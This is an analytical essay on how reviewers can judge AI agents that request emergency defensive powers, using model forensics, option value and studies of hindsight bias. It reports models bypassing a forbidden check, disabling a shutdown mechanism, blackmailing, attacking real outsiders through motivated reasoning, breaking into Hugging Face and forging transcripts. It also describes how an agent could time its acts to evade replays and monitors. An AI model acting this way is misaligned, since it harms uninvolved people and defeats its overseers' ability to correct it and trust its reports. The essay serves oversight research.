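OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The company therefore took about 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five more to confirm what had happened.

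Nobody had granted this agent access to the files, and it had not claimed to face a threat, so the case illustrates delay rather than reviewing a grant afterward. A faster review could not have made the data secret again, but it could have closed the hole, which stayed open for nearly three months to anyone else who found it. The agent could also have returned to take more data in that time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had set up lasting access, but neither the company nor the government was watching closely enough to stop it if it had.

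Live monitoring mainly shortens the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models during testing and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unplanned way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. An alarm ends the harm only if someone can act on it, and Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports Kwon's statement that staff can now stop the training when a model goes where it shouldn't.

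How soon a company reports a breach after noticing it depends more on its obligations than on technology. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification. The Australian government plans to introduce one in 2027.

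### The worth of keeping a choice open

A company can also reduce the loss by having the agent begin with actions that leave later choices open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explains why this is worth some sacrifice. They considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Cutting down a forest can't be undone, so if people expect to learn more about what it is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because they can use what they learn to decide later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

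Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who compares options by replacing each uncertain outcome with its average will choose irreversible actions too often. The value of keeping a choice open while information arrives is usually called option value.

Suppose the network agent asks to wipe the payroll server, which would remove any intruder but also destroy files that have no backup. There is an 80% chance that there is an intruder. Wiping the server saves $100,000 if there is one and costs $300,000 if there isn't. The expected saving is $80,000 and the expected cost is $60,000, so wiping is better than doing nothing by $20,000 on average.

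Now suppose the agent can instead disconnect the server for fifteen minutes, which costs 5 and holds off the intruder while an engineer checks the logs. If the engineer can tell whether the intruder is real, the company wipes the server only when it should and gains 75 on average, 55 more than if it wiped the server at once. All of the extra gain comes from the one case in five in which the engineer finds a false alarm and saves the files.

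The pause helps only if the engineer learns something during it. If the logs are ambiguous and nobody knows more at 3:15 than at 3:00, the pause loses 5 and gains nothing. It would also be worth much less with a good backup, since a mistaken wipe would then do little harm.

### When refusing is irreversible too

Option value favours refusing the agent's request only if granting it later would still work. Althoubi makes this assumption about his own checks. He accepts that they will sometimes refuse a valid action, and calls the loss "recoverable". This is reasonable for the commands and edits he studied, because the agent can correct the command and try again, and he assumes that nobody is attacking. But if an intruder is copying the staff's bank details at three o'clock and the company doesn't allow the defence until nine, the details will already have been stolen.

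Attackers also exploit flaws sooner than they used to. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that after the Medicare incident, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. This is a politician's round figure and may be well off. If it is even roughly right, a request to close a newly found hole can't safely wait until the next working day.

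In the same example, waiting is a mistake if an intruder can do enough damage in the meantime. Suppose the agent can't disconnect the server, so the company must either wipe it now or leave it running while the engineer looks. If a real intruder does another 80 of damage in those fifteen minutes, checking first is worth only 16 on average, while wiping at once is still worth 20. The two options break even at 75 of damage, so the company should wait for the engineer only if an intruder would do less than that.

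Often the agent can respond to the threat in a way that leaves more options open. It can suspend an account instead of deleting it, or save a copy of the server before wiping it. The company can prepare by testing its backups. But these milder defences can fail. An intruder who has already stolen a second password may return through another machine even though the first account is suspended. If only a permanent step would stop the intruder, a preference for reversible actions isn't enough to decide what to do. The company has to compare two permanent losses and how likely each one is.

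## Can a reviewer tell afterward whether an AI agent was sincere?

If, during a real intrusion, the network agent disconnects the machine that logs its activity, it can say that the intruder had reached that machine too. The reviewer can later see what the agent did, but not whether the disconnection was a sensible precaution, a mistake, or the reason it asked for defensive capability.

Model forensics, called model incrimination in earlier work, is the investigation of why an AI model took a particular action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the method, shows why the reason matters with the example of a model that deletes the code its company uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps thinking it was speeding up a slow program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat, but if it meant to escape monitoring,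 it will find a way around the filter. The essay classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

### How model forensics works

An investigator first has to save the full transcript of the agent's messages and commands, and a snapshot of the files, so that the agent can restart from any point in the original run. The investigator can't restore an outside website to its earlier state, so another language model may have to make up plausible replies from it.

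The investigator then reads the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, and at this stage uses it only to form hypotheses. The network agent might have written that the intruder could alter the log, or that the logging machine kept getting in its way, and either remark would be worth testing. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that tried the method in six test environments, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses even though it does not always reflect what drives the model.

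To test a hypothesis, the investigator changes one feature of the situation and runs the agent again. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, in *Why did my model do that*, used this method on the model Kimi K2.5, which had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's documents, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to watch and target a population. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs, but never when the legal review contained nothing troubling. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, a larger drop than any other single change produced.

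Singh and Kroiz also kept the content the same and changed the email's recipient. The model raised the alarm in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 29% when writing to a reporter and 11% when writing to landlords. A model that cared only about the ethics would presumably have warned everyone at similar rates, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too. The model's explanations were a poor guide to what affected its behavior. It endorsed many motives at once, and the ethical content had the largest effect but wasn't the reason it gave most often.

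Changing one thing at a time can mislead. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once Singh and Kroiz had removed several of the model's other reasons. An edit may also change more than the investigator intended. Someone who tries enough edits will probably find one that makes almost any bad behaviour disappear, so finding one is only weak evidence that the cause was innocent.

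For these reasons, the investigator looks for agreement between tests that don't share the same weakness. Nobody can check an explanation of why a model acted against a known correct answer, so *Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

For the network agent, the reviewer could replay the night 20 times as it happened and 20 times with every trace of the intruder removed. If the agent disconnects the logging machine in 18 of the unaltered replays and 1 of the altered ones, the intruder was probably the reason. If it does so in 18 and 17, the intruder made little difference, regardless of what the agent wrote about the threat.

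### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

One worked example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* is a small act of disobedience by Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of the model above. Investigators asked it to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then commit a file, which means saving it to the project's official history. Type errors are places where a program uses one kind of data as if it were another. The library already contained a great many, so the check blocked the commit. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, but its instructions prohibited bypassing it. It did so anyway in 13% of runs.

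The model often remarked in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested that it cheated to avoid effort. It also sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If it was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less when there was less to fix, and its cheating rate did fall smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. They also considered whether the model mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

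The investigators then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. A model trying to hide its cheating should choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after honest work, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not.

The essay concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but concedes that this could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised the choice as a test, or failed to understand it. It might also have been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. Finding no concealment is much weaker evidence than finding it would have been.

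### Two false alarms

The same essay collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the web search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up search results. The model appeared to be lying to protect its maker. Anthropic found that it had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection attack, which it had been trained to ignore.

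In one case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The models stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

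The essay gathers these cases to show that benign causes are common, so a reviewer can't use the cases to estimate what share of alarms are false. A benign cause also doesn't make the act harmless, because a confused agent that disables its shutdown mechanism is just as hard to stop as a scheming one.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model targeted a real person with no connection to the exercise, using deception to try to get malicious code into a software project the person maintained. In its reasoning it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, and had good reason to, the attack was a mistake rather than misalignment.

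Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary alone. The researchers started from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary to remove wording that misdescribed real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. In some, they undercut the supposed link with the exercise, for example by noting that the task had never named these people. In others, they stated outright that the people were not authorised targets or that the attack would have real-world consequences.

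The investigators started the model from each edited summary and either let it continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer. Another program simulated replies from the internet, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran the continuation 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications.

The model's answers responded to the evidence. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its actions did not respond. With all 16 in place it continued the attack in every run. ("Continued" includes preparing a further attack as well as attempting one.)

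The investigators then added a section to the summary in which they identified these as real outsiders and instructed the model not to attack them and to undo what it had already done. The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs and continued in three. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was also in the model's own summary, where an operator would not normally put it, and that summary still listed the next steps of the attack. This contradiction makes the three runs somewhat less shocking, though it is still hard to see how a careful agent would resolve it by attacking.

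Other models also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Only three models showed a clear gap when asked simply whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends partly on how the question is worded.

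The gap between a model's answers about harm and its behavior during a task may have a fairly innocent explanation. A question about harm directs the model's attention to it, while a model busy with a task may never raise the subject. Among the runs in which models attacked, the share with any explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. An agent that would have recognized the harm if it had stopped to think is careless rather than dishonest. Whether the agent was careless or lying, what it tells a reviewer afterward is poor evidence of what it considered when it acted.

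### The invalid justifications

Carelessness alone does not explain the reasons Mythos 5 gave. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument that were clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or bait, although many human programmers keep such a file.

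In about a third of answers, the model reasoned circularly that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. In 12% of answers, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fictional setting, although the model was released in June 2026.

Every invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would likely have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

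The model's answers also moved in the wrong direction over time. The investigators took the 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications, paused them after every turn, and asked about the maintainer again. As the attack progressed, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, which read only the commands and their results, judged that the new evidence pointed against any link with the exercise in 18 of those runs and in favour of a link in one.

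Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, and that its motive was most likely finishing the assigned task. They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them complete the work. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### The same test in 100 scenarios

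To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Eight models went through the set between two and five times each, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The investigators recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it mainly gave when it stopped short:

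| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
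| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, and a reviewer who only counted harmful acts would trust them equally. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well go further where attacking is easier. This is a good reason to ask about motive even when nothing has gone wrong.

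Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently when they are real. The newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, so they may have improved or may have just become better at recognising the test.

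### Anthropic changes its account

Anthropic also had incidents, during hacking exercises in which it told its models they had no internet access but a configuration error gave them access. In July 2026 the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this defence and replies that the idea of a model's "belief" needs more careful thought when the model engages in motivated reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as the two alignment problems behind the incidents.

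In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew its earlier explanation. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The assessment covers four incidents. The one that most worried the company also involved Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding history. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it did not interpret it that way during the task.

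The company also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

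A reminder of the permitted scope worked in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The condition attached to an emergency grant could lose its effect just as quickly, which is another reason to have software enforce it.

Two other models in the assessment behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour looks more like an honest mistake caused by bad reasoning.

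An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It broke into several outside systems, then noticed the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model saw the name, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original transcript alone suggests good faith, but a reviewer who has a single transcript may be seeing unusually good behavior.

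### Neither sincere nor a pretext

If an agent makes a claim sincerely, its actions should change when the evidence for the claim changes. Mythos 5's claim that its target was simulated fails this test, because stronger evidence changed the model's statements far more than its actions.

The statement was a pretext only if Mythos 5 was using it as cover. The model wrote most of its arguments in its chain of thought before anyone questioned it, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading.

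Some results hint at the opposite. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had conceded some risk, it took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic considers the last result inconclusive because the tools' output is sometimes fabricated.

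There may be no single answer to what the model believed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that a model holds a belief at one point in a text and lacks it at another, or that one internal process drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. In either case, a reviewer couldn't sharply distinguish misalignment from a mistake, because the distinction depends on what the model knew.

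The reviewer can still reach a useful verdict by asking separately whether the threat determined what the agent did and whether the agent set out to deceive. Replays can often settle the first question, but the second may have to remain unresolved. For the network agent, the reviewer might conclude that the intruder was not why it disconnected the logging machine, but be unable to show that it lied. That verdict is reason enough to stop accepting the agent's word when it next asks for the same power, though the consequences of a proven pretext are a separate matter.

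Better tools for reading logs would do little for an agent that already reads them correctly when it has nothing at stake. It would make more sense to show the raw log entries to a fresh copy of the model, or to another model, and ask whether there is an intruder. This second reader should not see the first agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

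### Motive in the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had almost no excuse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's early account was that its agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It concluded instead that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

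This makes sense given the agents' situation. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers, so they had little need to steal any. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist.

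METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This fits the definition of misalignment much better than anything Mythos 5 did, because we don't have to argue about what the agents knew. However, a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

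These agents also found a way to forge transcripts, making them show one command when the agents had run another. METR detected such forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A forged transcript would mislead a model forensics investigator, who would be replaying actions the agent never took.

The inquiry took three investigators six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits, and they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. No company will do this every time an agent disconnects a server. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A company that reviews emergency grants could similarly check every grant quickly and fully investigate motive only in the few cases where the agent's actions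 do not match its claim.

### Where the evidence is weak

Both the chain of thought and the answers to later questions come from the model under investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify either, but that they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will lose their best source of hypotheses. Companies could train agents to report their own misconduct, but those reports would also come from the agent, so investigators would have to check them against all the other evidence.

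Many users of a model see only a summary of its reasoning, written by a second model, and the summary can mislead them. In the AISI replays, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained what looked like a refusal to continue the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model was refusing to write the summary, so a reviewer could easily mistake its refusal for the agent's own.

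An agent may also notice that it is in a replay. If it recognises the test and behaves well, it will clear itself. It may instead conclude that nothing is real and do things it would not do on a live network, which makes it look worse than it is. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model suspected a simulation so often. Models sometimes say they suspect a simulation during real work too, at a rate of 0.76% in one set of OpenAI's internal traffic, so an agent's statement that it thought it was in a simulation proves little by itself.

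Investigators can't replay some incidents, for example when the company didn't keep a copy of the files or the agent dealt with an outside service that has since changed. An incident involving a real intruder is an extreme case. Investigators can make up the intruder's next move, but they can't know whether the agent was responding to something missing from the log.

A more capable agent could also choose when to act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has plausible deniability, which could defeat the simplest test of the network agent. Suppose the agent wants to replace a password that its supervisors use to monitor it, and waits for a night when an intruder has stolen that password. If the reviewer replays the night without the intruder, the agent does nothing because it has no cover. The result would wrongly suggest that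 it acted only to counter the threat.

A better replay would keep the intruder but remove the other benefit of replacing the stolen password, for example by giving the supervisors a different way to monitor the agent. If the agent then leaves the password in place, the threat was not its main reason for replacing it. But the reviewer has to guess the hidden purpose before testing for it, and an agent that has several purposes or suspects a replay could still pass.

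### Do these findings apply to an agent that reports a threat?

None of these incidents involved an agent that claimed to be under threat. Testers had told the models to break into computers, often with safeguards switched off, and the models broke into the wrong ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would make a false claim. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that their results extend beyond hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

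The pattern of reasoning probably carries over to defensive agents better than the rates do. Mythos 5 had a task it could not finish by permitted means, and believing that its target was simulated would have made a forbidden route acceptable. Believing that there is an intruder could likewise make a forbidden route acceptable to an agent whose work keeps running into a restriction. The defensive agent is easier to judge in one respect, because a reviewer can check login records and other machines for evidence of the intruder. But its excuse is also more respectable, so the reviewer may be more willing to accept it.

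In earlier experiments that put models under threat, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, in simulated workplaces. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites two results that count against the natural explanation that a model facing deletion was trying to save itself. When Hopman and colleagues removed a single instruction, which told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the model's blackmail rate fell from 86% of runs to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

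If such a model had claimed self-defence, the claim would have matched its chain of thought but left out much of what caused the behaviour. However, these models did not ask for defensive powers, and later versions reportedly do much better on the original scenarios.

A closer test would give an agent a routine job on a network, with a restriction that makes the job harder, and let it request emergency powers. Researchers could vary whether there is an intruder and whether the emergency powers would also lift the restriction. An honest agent's requests should depend only on whether there is an intruder. If the agent made more requests when the powers would lift the restriction, even with no intruder present, the increase would measure how much its goal of finishing the job affects the threats it reports.

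## Does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

By nine o'clock the reviewer usually knows whether there was an intruder, but she has to judge what the network agent did at three, when nobody knew. Knowing the outcome can distort that judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time, and it can occur even when the reviewer knows exactly what the odds were.

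### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested 76 Stanford students on a story about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could lodge under the bridge and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

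One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence at a trial. In their version, the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The students were to hold the city responsible only if a flood had been more than 10% likely given the information available when it decided. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently.

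| Group | Thought the precaution was required |
|---|---|
| Hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial, with the warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Most students at the trials therefore condemned a choice that three-quarters of the students at the hearing had made themselves. The warning made almost no difference, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have heard the instruction without following it. In the experiments where thinking about other outcomes did help, people had to state their reasons or write them down.

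A trial also invites people to assign blame, which might explain part of the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the students at the trials also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. But students who reached the same decision gave similar estimates whether or not they knew about the flood, which weakens this reply. Some may have decided whether to assign blame first and then chosen an estimate to match.

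Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, cautions against assuming that real juries behave like these students. Jurors deliberate together, the stakes are higher, and a defence lawyer can argue against hindsight. But few of these protections exist when a company reviews an agent's request, and an engineer who reviews it in the ten minutes before a meeting is in much the same position as the students.

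### Fischhoff's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first described hindsight bias in 1975. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) recounts the experiment. People read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and four ways it might have ended. One group estimated how likely each ending was without being told which had happened. Each of the other four groups was told that a different ending had happened, and estimated how likely they would have thought it without that information. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they believed had happened. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), this is because people don't realise how much learning of an event has changed their view of the world.

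Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. In a second study of 608 people, Chen and colleagues repeated a related experiment from 1977 and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

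A study can miss a real effect, so the two failures do not show that the bias is absent. There is also much more evidence for it than Fischhoff's war story. Sanchirico cites a count of nearly 130 experiments that found the bias by various methods. In one that Peters describes, doctors and medical students read about four patients. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it as the most likely, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't. But the mixed replications are a good reason not to assume that the bias has a fixed size or to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

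Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges and told a random half what harm had followed. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. The judges were young, with one to eight years of experience, and earlier studies of judges had given inconsistent results. Oeberst and Goeckenjan also argue that thinking more will not remove the bias, because it comes from careful reasoning about causes. People looking for an explanation of what happened give weight to the facts that point toward that outcome and neglect the others.

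### When the odds are known

A reviewer who knows exactly how risky a decision was can still judge it more harshly if it turned out badly. In a study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, which Peters describes, people learned that 8% of patients die from a heart operation and then rated a surgeon's decision to operate. They rated it higher if the patient had lived. The first version of the experiment had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 participants, showed each person only one ending, and found that the outcome still affected the ratings.

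The severity of the harm can also affect the verdict. Peters cites a study in which anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. A reviewer may similarly judge the network agent more harshly if disconnecting the payroll server delayed 2,000 salaries than if an administrator reconnected it before anyone noticed, even though the agent knew the same things in both cases.

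In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń used ten experiments with 2,043 people to study how outcomes change blame. In one, a strawberry farmer decides that her workers' lodgings don't need flood protection this year. Either the river stays low, or a storm that nobody predicted kills three people. Participants who read about the deaths thought the farmer had less reason to expect a dry season, was more negligent, and deserved more blame.

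The effect was much weaker when people saw both endings together. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence that the effect is a bias, since it mostly disappears when people can consider whether the outcome should matter. Punishment was an exception. Even after reflection, many people seem to think a worse result deserves more punishment.

### False alarms, lucky pretexts and attacks that never happened

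In most of these experiments, the outcome was harm that someone had failed to prevent. A reviewer of an agent's defensive actions also has to judge cases where the agent acted against a danger that may not have existed.

Police searches are a closer comparison. In a 1989 study by Casper, Benedict and Perry, which Kamin and Rachlinski summarise, students and adults on jury duty assessed a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal police search. The legality of a search does not depend on what the police find, yet participants had more sympathy for the person suing when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence. In 1991 Kagehiro and colleagues found a similar effect when students judged warrantless police searches made with someone else's consent.

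Reviewers who let the outcome affect their verdict on an agent will be too hard on honest mistakes and too easy on an agent that exploits the presence of a real intruder. A reviewer who corrects for this only by being more lenient will help both the honest agent and the dishonest one, which already looks better than it should.

A successful defence causes a different problem, because it can look unnecessary afterward. Suppose Duluth had hired the operator, and he had raised the bridge just before the barge arrived. There would have been no flood, and a taxpayer might have wondered why the city was paying for an operator all winter. The network agent might likewise disconnect the payroll server 30 seconds after a thief logs in. At nine o'clock the reviewer would find no files missing, just as after a false alarm. The disconnection may also have destroyed the best evidence of the thief, such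 as the programs running in the server's memory.

The reviewer should therefore look for signs of the threat, since she can learn very little from an absence of damage. The company can make this easier by having software save the server's memory and open connections before the agent cuts the server off. If that would take too long, the company should at least keep a copy of the login records on another machine.

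### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Sanchirico objects that much of what people call hindsight bias may be sound reasoning. An outcome is evidence about how likely it was, and therefore about what a well-placed person probably knew. If a product injures someone, the product is more likely to have been dangerous, and the manufacturer was well placed to notice the danger. Likewise, finding drugs in a search can suggest that the police had good grounds for suspicion, including small signs they found hard to describe in court.

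He illustrates this with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other holds the reverse. A coin toss decides which urn to use. One group sees a ball drawn from it in private. A second group knows only that this happened, so it should think there is a 50% chance that the ball was red. The experimenter then puts the ball back and draws a red ball in front of everyone. The urn is now more likely to be the mostly red one, so the second group should raise its estimate that the private ball was red to 62.5%. The second group has used a later event to learn something about what the first group knew.

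The same reasoning can apply to sincerity. Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's sincere alarms are about real intruders. If an agent invents alarms regardless of what is happening on the network, perhaps one in ten will coincide with a real intruder. A reviewer who starts out 90% confident that the agent is sincere should drop to 50% after a false alarm, because a sincere mistake and an invented alarm are then equally likely. After a real intrusion, she should rise to almost 99%. But if the agent saves its pretexts for nights when there is an intruder, a real intrusion is not evidence that it was sincere.

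Sanchirico's argument holds only if the person was in a position to know more than the reviewer and may be unable or unwilling to reveal it all. If the second group were shown the private ball, they would learn nothing more from the public one about what the first group had seen. An agent's record can come close to that kind of full disclosure. If the reviewer has every log entry the agent read before three o'clock, she knows what it knew about the intruder, and its motive could not have given it extra information. A false alarm is then no better evidence of a pretext than of bad luck, and a reviewer who still marks the agent down for it is showing bias.

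The defence still holds where the record has gaps, for example if the agent could have edited the log or looked at a machine that does not keep one. A reviewer can also legitimately use the outcome to decide where to look. A reviewer who learns that the supposed theft was a backup might check whether the agent had the backup schedule in its notes when it made the claim.

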